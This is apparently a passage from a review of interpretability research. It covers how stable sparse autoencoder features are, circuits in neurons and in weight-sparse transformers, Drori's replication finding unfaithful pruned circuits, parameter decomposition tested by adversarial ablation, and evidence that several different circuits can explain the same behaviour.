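If SAE features are real parts of a model, training a second SAE should find them again. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. The table gives the percentage of shared features for two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

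| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction and several other scores were already close to the reference at 25 to 50 million tokens, so two SAEs can perform about equally well with mostly different features. A looser comparison gave higher agreement. For 67% of the BatchTopK features at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matched the feature to the same partner in the reference SAE. Partners may still differ in meaning. In one moderately similar pair of ReLU features, the automated description was about medical topics for one feature and about mathematical expressions and code for the other.

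Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, if several conditions hold. The most important is that only one set of features, ignoring their order, minimises the loss. This is the identifiability condition from factor analysis, and a language model's activations are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account of the disagreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Ghosh and colleagues' figures, but all the SAEs had the same training data, and a feature needed only a matching decoder direction to count as reappearing. Most features reappeared in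 either nearly every run or almost none.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable features.

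The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, the four test scores determined a plane but not the two axes within it. An unstable feature may therefore describe something real using an arbitrary choice of axes, and naming it would be as arbitrary as naming one of the rotated factors. Stability is better evidence, but it shows only that SAEs reliably find a direction in the activations, which the model might still not use as a unit.

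### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

SAEs are useful for tracing circuits only if they improve on the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with neurons on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons or SAE features by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set the rest to their average values. A circuit is faithful if it preserves the model's preference for the correct verb, and complete if removing it eliminates that preference.

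Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons measured the MLP's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron just before this mixing, in coordinates that the non-linear step makes privileged, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating effects closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of SAEs, which leave part of the activations unexplained.

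The researchers then traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", similar to those Anthropic researchers had found in a different model using cross-layer transcoders. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

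These results do not show that neurons are as easy to understand as SAE features. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left out 234 others that also had large effects. Turner and colleagues found that weights between features were generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons. The main comparison used only one simple grammatical task and one published set of SAEs, though Arora and colleagues report supporting results on two Gemma models.

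A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the largest effects on the model's verb prediction, removed the weakest connections between them, and measured how well the rest reproduced that prediction. Reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections, an average of 100 into each neuron.

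## Transformers trained with most weights at zero

The circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama had few neurons but about 100 connections per neuron. Gao and colleagues address this problem by training transformers that have few connections. They can then describe a circuit in terms of the model's own neurons and weights, without an SAE.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token, called channels. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in each matrix. They start with a dense model and lower this fraction over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can return if its next update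 is large enough.

Unlike soft-thresholding, this cut does not shrink the remaining weights. The researchers choose the number of non-zero weights directly instead of adjusting a penalty to reach it. A smooth approximation to a penalty on that number gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. A similar rule keeps the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer.

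Sparse weights also prevent arbitrary rotations of the residual stream, because a rotation would make most of the zero weights non-zero. The limit on non-zero weights therefore favours axes that need few connections, much as zeros in the loadings fix the axes of a factor model.

The number of non-zero weights and the total size of the model can vary separately. Doubling the model's width while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives each neuron about half as many connections on average. The wider model can still compute everything the narrower one can, because it can place those connections in more ways.

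### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name.

They define a circuit as a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is one non-zero weight. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another therefore accounts for three nodes and two edges.

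To find the smallest circuit for a task, they give every node a switch. Turning a switch off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data, at every position. They train the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of active nodes. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope for training to follow, so they use the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. After choosing the nodes, they rescale and shift the circuit's outputs to improve its calibration, though they are not sure this step is justified in general.

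Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers instead froze the circuit's nodes and left the rest intact, performance on the task collapsed. By this test, the circuits are sufficient and necessary for the task.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted. Suppose a circuit contains ten neurons and ten channels that they read from. In a dense model, all 100 edges between them are counted, even if only ten matter, because the method removes nodes and not individual edges, whereas a sparse model has only the edges whose weights are nonzero after training. Comparing the number of nodes as well would help show whether the sparse model's computation is simpler or just involves fewer nonzero weights.

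Freezing nodes at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, and requires that any two values the explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports evidence that the circuits may not match the models' real computation.

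### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it uses one attention head. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies information, called the value, mainly from the tokens whose keys match best.

At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer write to two residual channels. One channel is positive for either kind of mark, so it indicates that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. The attention head in layer 10 uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. The last token's query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the last token. A positive value there raises the probability of a double quotation mark, and a negative value raises the probability of a single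 one.

Both channels depend on the same two tokens and differ only in a sign, so a reader could not distinguish them from a list of their inputs. The same is true of the two protein features that share sites 3 and 26.

The explanation is simple enough to check in detail. For example, Gao and colleagues replaced the head's query with a constant throughout the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, though it misses some of what the query does elsewhere. Only some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning across all the training text.

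### Counting brackets

In a second task, the model has to close a list of numbers with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found does this in three steps:

1. An opening bracket activates three residual channels, which an attention head in layer 2 combines into a single "open bracket" value.
2. The head attends almost equally to all the tokens so far, so it computes the average of this value and writes it to another channel as a measure of nesting depth.
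3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. It responds only when the depth exceeds a threshold, and then raises the probability of two closing brackets.

An average is an unreliable way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. With 20 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.1 and a flat list with one has an average of 0.05, so a threshold between those values separates them. But if the nested list grows to 50 tokens, its average falls to 0.04, below the flat list's 0.05.

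Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model, which closed long nested lists incorrectly. The errors closely tracked the strength of the depth channel. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. These tests are more convincing than ablation because they apply the explanation to inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

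Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging method, but small models could also struggle with long lists for other reasons. The match with the depth channel is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, but the researchers had that channel only in the sparse model.

The simple three-step description also leaves out part of the network. The attention in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, and seems mostly to amplify what layer 2 wrote there. Gao and colleagues removed it and scaled up the output of layer 2 to compensate. They warn that careless manual adjustments of this kind can hide superposition.

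The third circuit they examined by hand tracks the type of a variable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the variable. When the name appears again later, another head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. The table shows how many edges connect the main components of each circuit to the rest of the network.

| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network |
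|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |

The string circuit has 41 edges, and Gao and colleagues think someone could discover it just by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance. They doubt this would work for the other two circuits. They chose all three because the circuits looked simple, so a typical circuit is probably harder to understand.

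Some features also take more than two values. The depth channel, for instance, has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Many circuits still worked when the researchers restricted every node to two values. This succeeded less often in models with fewer non-zero weights, even though their circuits were smaller, so the two measures of simplicity favour different levels of sparsity.

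### Explaining one weight at a time

A component may play roles outside the task that a circuit describes, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe individual weights across all the text a model processes. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) quotes the project's standard for success, a short piece of code that correctly predicts when a weight matters.

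For each weight, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 short Python functions, each of which is true at some tokens and false at others. They then scored each function f with two numbers:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_off − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not-f − L₀)/(L_off − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L_off is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_f is the loss with the weight present only where the function is true, and L_not-f is the loss with the weight present only where the function is false. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, meaning that the weight matters where the function is true and hardly anywhere else.

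One weight in Gao and colleagues' model fits this pattern almost perfectly. Removing it raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" undid the whole increase, while restoring it everywhere else undid none.

A weight counts as interpretable if the best function has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and is true for at most half of all tokens. A function that is true for a random 40% of tokens would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so a random function should not pass.

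Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to non-zero weights from two sparse models and two dense ones. In the strictest version, a weight's description has to pass the test on new text and remain clearly better than an uninterpretable weight's description across new samples of text. The table gives the share of weights that passed.

| Model | Training text | Weights with a robust description |
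|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Varied text | 0.4% |

The study's summary gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12–31%, which includes descriptions that work on new text whether or not they pass the stricter test. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter test therefore eliminates most of the apparent successes in dense models, which widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models.

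Even so, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models have no robust description. Some may need a richer language than short functions of nearby tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function of the current token alone scored −0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the functions could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Other weights have such small effects that random variation hides any pattern.

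The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing that model moved the percentages by as much as 30 points, but the four models being compared stayed in the same order. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

A successful description identifies when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight contributes. It can still add detail missing from a short label for the whole neuron, which can be accurate yet leave out much of what the neuron's inputs do. In Gao and colleagues' model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and the descriptions distinguish single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speaking, such as "whispered", also has weights that suppress it after "thought" and "believed".

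### What sparse training costs

Making the weights sparser while keeping the model the same size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions of ordinary code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. Larger sparse models could therefore be more capable and easier to interpret, if researchers could afford to train them.

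Sparse models currently need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Much of this gap comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work, including calculations with scattered non-zero weights. Many neurons also stop responding during training, which wastes further computation. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they do not expect sparse networks of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

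They also could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) lists this as a limit researchers have yet to overcome. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the existing models.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained larger, less sparse models, with about 416 million weights, to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Their sparsest models set 90% of the weights to zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights, or 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. They found that the details of a circuit can change with the pruning threshold and the level of detail used to compare circuits, even when a coarser description stays the same,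 so a small circuit is partly a product of the method used to extract it.

Sparse weights may not be necessary if the aim is only to label neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small transformer on children's stories with dense weights, but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. In an automated test of neuron descriptions, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. About 12 neurons were typically enough to reproduce one prediction. Each neuron can still have a weight on every residual channel, so this design makes the features easier to name but doesn't reduce the number of connections.

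### Bridges to dense models

Since the most capable models will probably stay dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and added a pair of maps, called a bridge, before every attention and MLP block. One map converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and the other converts them back. A bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations.

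Training penalises errors in both conversions. It also runs hybrid models, which take their early layers from one model and their later layers from the other, and adjusts the sparse model so that the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's. This encourages the two models to perform corresponding computations at each layer, which matching only their final outputs would not do.

The researchers tested bridges between two four-layer models. In the sparse model, they chose a channel that records the type of quotation mark and computed how it would change if a double mark became a single one. They converted this change with a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that helps predict whether a line of code ends in a colon. This moved the dense model's prediction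 in the expected direction, but less strongly.

These results show that a feature from the sparse model can identify a direction that affects the dense model's behaviour, but the dense model may calculate the feature differently. The researchers also tested only two channels, which they chose by hand. Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds of model have difficulty predicting largely the same tokens. This may be because their circuits are similar, or because some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

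### Sparser attention in an existing model

Another option is to change a dense model after its original training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, do this for attention, where every token can normally receive information from all the earlier ones. They add a gate between each pair of tokens i and j, which is open with probability

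σ(q_i · k_j),

where q_i is the query of the receiving token, k_j is the key of the other token and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the model's loss stays below a chosen limit. The pressure towards sparsity increases while the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above.

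GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. This left GPT-2 with fewer than ten connections per attention head for a text of 64 tokens. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

The gates depend on the queries and keys, so different texts open different connections. The weight matrices stay dense, unlike those in Gao and colleagues' models. This kind of sparsity resembles activation sparsity, applied to the connections between tokens.

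It still made circuits smaller. When the task was to copy a sequence of letters, 61 attention heads accounted for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the correct answer, compared with 9 in the sparse version. Across several tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse version, five heads carried 80% of the effect of the features for "large" on the answer, compared with more than 40 in the original.

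The new circuits overlap only partly with the original ones, so the extra training seems to reorganise the computation as well as remove unused connections. An explanation of the sparse version therefore applies to a slightly different model. The explanation is still suitable for anyone who plans to use the sparse version, but it is weaker evidence about the original model.

### Splitting a dense matrix into two sparse ones

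Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, keep the original model and rewrite its weight matrices. They approximate a matrix W by a product AB, in which both A and B are mostly zeros. If h is the input to the matrix, then

hW ≈ Σ_i z_i B_i, where z_i = h · A_i.

Each new unit i has reading weights A_i, a column of A, and writing weights B_i, a row of B. Both are sparse, so the unit reads from few inputs and changes few outputs. Researchers can then remove units one at a time, as they would neurons or SAE features.

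The method chooses A and B to minimise the average squared difference between hW and hAB on a sample of real activations, with a fixed total number of non-zero weights. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, as in sparse PCA, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate method that improves each matrix in turn. They also tried matching W directly, without activations. At high sparsity, this reproduced the weights more accurately but the model's behaviour less accurately, because it used some of the limited non-zero weights on inputs that rarely occur.

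Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in models of various sizes, up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, a few thousand tokens of text were enough for a good replacement, compared with about a million for a transcoder. The circuits they extracted also had fewer connections than transcoder circuits of equal accuracy.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 was harder, because the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. The researchers then retrained the non-zero weights, keeping their positions fixed, and the loss fell to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights, using a version of Gao and colleagues' method, had a loss of 3.45. The decomposition used less than 1% as many tokens as training from scratch, not counting those used to train GPT-2 originally.

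The comparison does not test the extreme sparsity that made Gao and colleagues' circuits readable. About 68% of the weights were zero, which left roughly 1 in 3 nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' work. The model trained from scratch also had no limit on its activations. On two of the four tasks, the two approaches gave similar circuits. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely affected its answers or improved them, whereas the circuits from the decomposition did matter to the answers.

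Yan and colleagues also compared their sparse units with exact decompositions into dense units, which needed more connections to preserve the same behaviour. This result is less informative than it looks because, in the matrix they tested, selecting even one dense unit adds 3,840 connections (3,072 reading weights and 768 writing weights).

Other choices of units may also be reasonable. Yan and colleagues do not establish when a matrix has a unique sparse decomposition, and they note that the units can depend on the starting point, the sample of text and the chosen sparsity. Some units also interact because they feed into the same non-linear step, so the effect of removing two together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

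## Whether localised features behave as separate modules

As the interactions between Yan and colleagues' sparse units suggest, a feature with few connections may still not work as a separate module. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change something and see what happens. There are three things to test:

1. Removing the part has a confined effect. It changes the behaviour that the part serves and little else, by an amount that doesn't depend on which other parts are present.
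2. The part has a stable role, so it does the same thing in every context.
3. The part can be recombined, so it still does its job alongside parts it has not occurred with before.

Restricted Boltzmann machines are more likely to pass these tests because hidden units that share few inputs barely inhibit one another. This helps explain why Tubiana and colleagues could design proteins by fixing a single unit. Features in deep networks are harder to treat as separate modules because they multiply one another and feed into further features.

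### Two ways for sparse features to interact

Suppose a model's output is the product of two features, y = z₁z₂, and each feature depends on a single input. When both features equal 1, the output is 1. Setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 1. The two features' separate effects therefore add up to 2, twice their joint effect.

The effect of z₁ also depends on z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 raises the output when z₂ is 1, lowers it when z₂ is −1 and does nothing when z₂ is 0. Someone who had only seen z₁ vary when z₂ was 1 would therefore be wrong about its effect at other values of z₂. Products like this are common in transformers, since an attention head multiplies each value by a number that depends on a query and a key.

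If the output is instead the larger of the two features, removing either one has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. An analyst who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Dependencies also multiply with depth. If each unit reads 5 units in the layer below, a unit in the first layer depends on 5 inputs, one in the second on up to 25 and one in the third on up to 125. Moving that third-layer unit into another model could require moving up to 30 units beneath it as well. If all layers are equally wide, each unit feeds an average of 5 units in the layer above, so removing one can disturb about 125 units three layers up.

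### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment on weight-sparse transformers trained on simple stories and checked whether the resulting circuits matched what the original models do.

In the first of three tasks, the model completes a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". In the second, the text mentions two people, and the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the person mentioned first. In the third, the model chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

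The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than those of a dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the extra edges in dense models cannot explain the difference.

The circuits also looked readable. For example, one node seemed to record the first person's gender and lower the score of "him" if that person was female. But Drori found four signs that the circuits were unfaithful.

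First, pruning could find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have. Drori changed the first task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these nonsense answers a probability of about 95%. Reaching a similar loss on the real task took only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few. The search has a lot of freedom, since there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000.

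Second, pruning removed important attention patterns. In one original model, an attention head attended from the last word back to the person's name. The pruned circuit kept no queries or keys for this head, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the only value nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A reader could not tell from the circuit that the original head attended to the name.

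Third, some nodes changed their role. One node was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names after pruning. Another separated questions from statements only in the pruned model. A label based on what such a node does after pruning would describe only the pruned model.

The fourth problem was that many circuits did not generalise. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starting points, using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied mainly on the second rule. Seventy-seven runs reached the target loss, but many of those circuits assigned almost no probability to the right answer on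 same-gender prompts.

These results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. Their bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted the unpruned model's errors on long lists, whereas a circuit that had learned the second pronoun rule would have failed an equivalent test. However, they are confident in these mechanisms only for the kinds of text in their tasks.

### How normalisation helps a small circuit

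Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which divides a token's activations by their overall size. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream, so that size falls and the division enlarges whatever is left.

Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, and the rest of the stream has a size of 30 in other directions. The nodes add up to 10 and the whole stream has a size of about 31.6, so the value in the correct direction is 0.32 after normalisation. If pruning keeps five of those nodes and shrinks the rest of the stream to a size of 1, the nodes add up to only 0.5, but the whole stream now has a size of 1.12, so the normalised value is 0.45. The five nodes seem to do more than the original hundred, although dividing by the original 31.6 would have given them only 0.016.

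When Drori froze the divisors at their original values, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. The circuits also generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Freezing the divisors prevents pruning from exploiting changes in them, but it does not make the circuits faithful.

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The next step would be to prune with a better test of faithfulness and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Such a test is hard to design. Drori removed nodes one at a time to find the 20 most important, then counted how many of them were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes had no readable meaning and may only have kept the activations in their normal range.

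Drori also set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Averages might have been more faithful, but they would have added around 100 nodes to the circuit for the simple "he" or "she" task.

### Removing parts in any combination

A commenter on Drori's work, who develops a method called parameter decomposition, suggested a more general explanation. If pruning can remove any set of nodes from a large network, it can remove nodes that matter individually but whose effects cancel out. Suppose a circuit contributes 1 to the output, and two nodes outside it contribute +5 and −5. Removing both leaves the output at 1, so the circuit looks complete, but removing only the first changes the output to −4. With thousands of nodes available, pruning can balance the removals to produce almost any output, which could explain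 the nonsense circuit.

The commenter proposes removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or having an adversary search for the subset whose removal does the most damage. A faithful circuit should keep working in either case.

An adversary with no limits is too strict a test, though. If 10,000 irrelevant nodes each push the output up or down by 0.01 at random, together they typically change it by about 1. An adversary that removes only the 5,000 or so negative ones raises the output by about 50, so a correct explanation can fail because of noise alone. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit the noise in each text separately.

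### Choosing parts by how the model uses them

Parameter decomposition looks for parts that pass this kind of test, whether or not they have few inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale and tested components by removing random combinations of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary and applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

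They approximate each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

where V_c holds the reading weights of component c and U_c its writing weights. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns. For every token, a second network estimates how necessary each component is, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each component by a number between g_c and 1, chosen at random or by the adversary, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A component with g_c = 0 can therefore be present, absent or anywhere in between.

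Both lists of weights can be dense, so the components need not be localised. They are sparse in the sense that the model needs only a small fraction of them at once. Of the 38,912 available, about 10,000 ended up in use, and a typical token needed 205.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the strict test with a deliberately bad decomposition. It has a separate component for every text in the training data, and each component reproduces the model's output on that text alone. Each would work perfectly with all the others removed, but together they would be a lookup table that would not explain how the model works. This decomposition fails the strict test because the test allows the other components to be partly present. If a decomposition passes, the components needed for one text can be added to those needed for another without spoiling either output. This is a form of the recombination test, and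 passing it would let researchers combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model.

What counts as an explanation depends heavily on the test. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the components behind this prediction, first with all the other components removed, and then with random and adversarial removals. The table gives the probability of "her" with each resulting set of components.

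| Components kept | All others removed | Others removed at random | Others removed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components are easy to explain. Four carry the femaleness of "princess" to the next word, and two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. They also work on "The lady lost". But they leave out the components that suppress other predictions, and the adversary can use those to change the answer. The larger set is closer to what the model does but much harder to interpret, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all of it. For "The prince lost", 95 of the same 150 components reappear at the same word, which means that many of them keep a similar role in a similar context.

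The decomposition as a whole is only partly robust. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40 after 320 steps. Keeping only the necessary components raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached with about 9% of its training computation. Some components also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

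However, the method did not split its features when it had room to. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 components across an eightfold range in the number available, while the number of transcoder features grew with the space available.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one component by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked and disturbed unrelated text less than conventional fine-tuning on 10 examples. With 947 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects both near the emoticons and elsewhere. The researchers chose this behaviour because it seemed to involve few components, so the edit shows that a confined change is possible but not how often it would be.

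### More than one explanation can pass

Even if an explanation passes a test, a different one may pass it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that each gave the right answer on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

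One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If a reader treats anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "or". With a cut-off of 1.5, it computes "and". Both readings fit every input, but they lead to different accounts of the next layer.

The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Preferring sparser explanations did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but it did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. A language model uses the same weights for far more than four tasks, which should rule out some explanations, but it is also vastly larger, which may allow more of them.

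Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second, penalising reuse of the first one's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time.

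This may reflect the test more than GPT-2. Removing the first circuit alone lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. If the second explanation is right, adversarial ablation should show it.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.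 To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

Chen and colleagues forced their circuits to differ, whereas Makou and colleagues compared the circuits that an ordinary search returned. The two results are compatible, because a behaviour can have a common core that most searches find and still permit very different circuits if someone looks for them. Makou and colleagues therefore have good reason to recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that recur, a sensible precaution with the features of sparse autoencoders too.

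### Evidence from trained models

Whether a part passes the tests can depend on its size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. With one extraction method, a median of 89% of the large parts used for one example belonged to a set that recurred in at least half of the examples. But the effects of these large parts were not confined to one task, since removing the circuit for one task hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuit for another.

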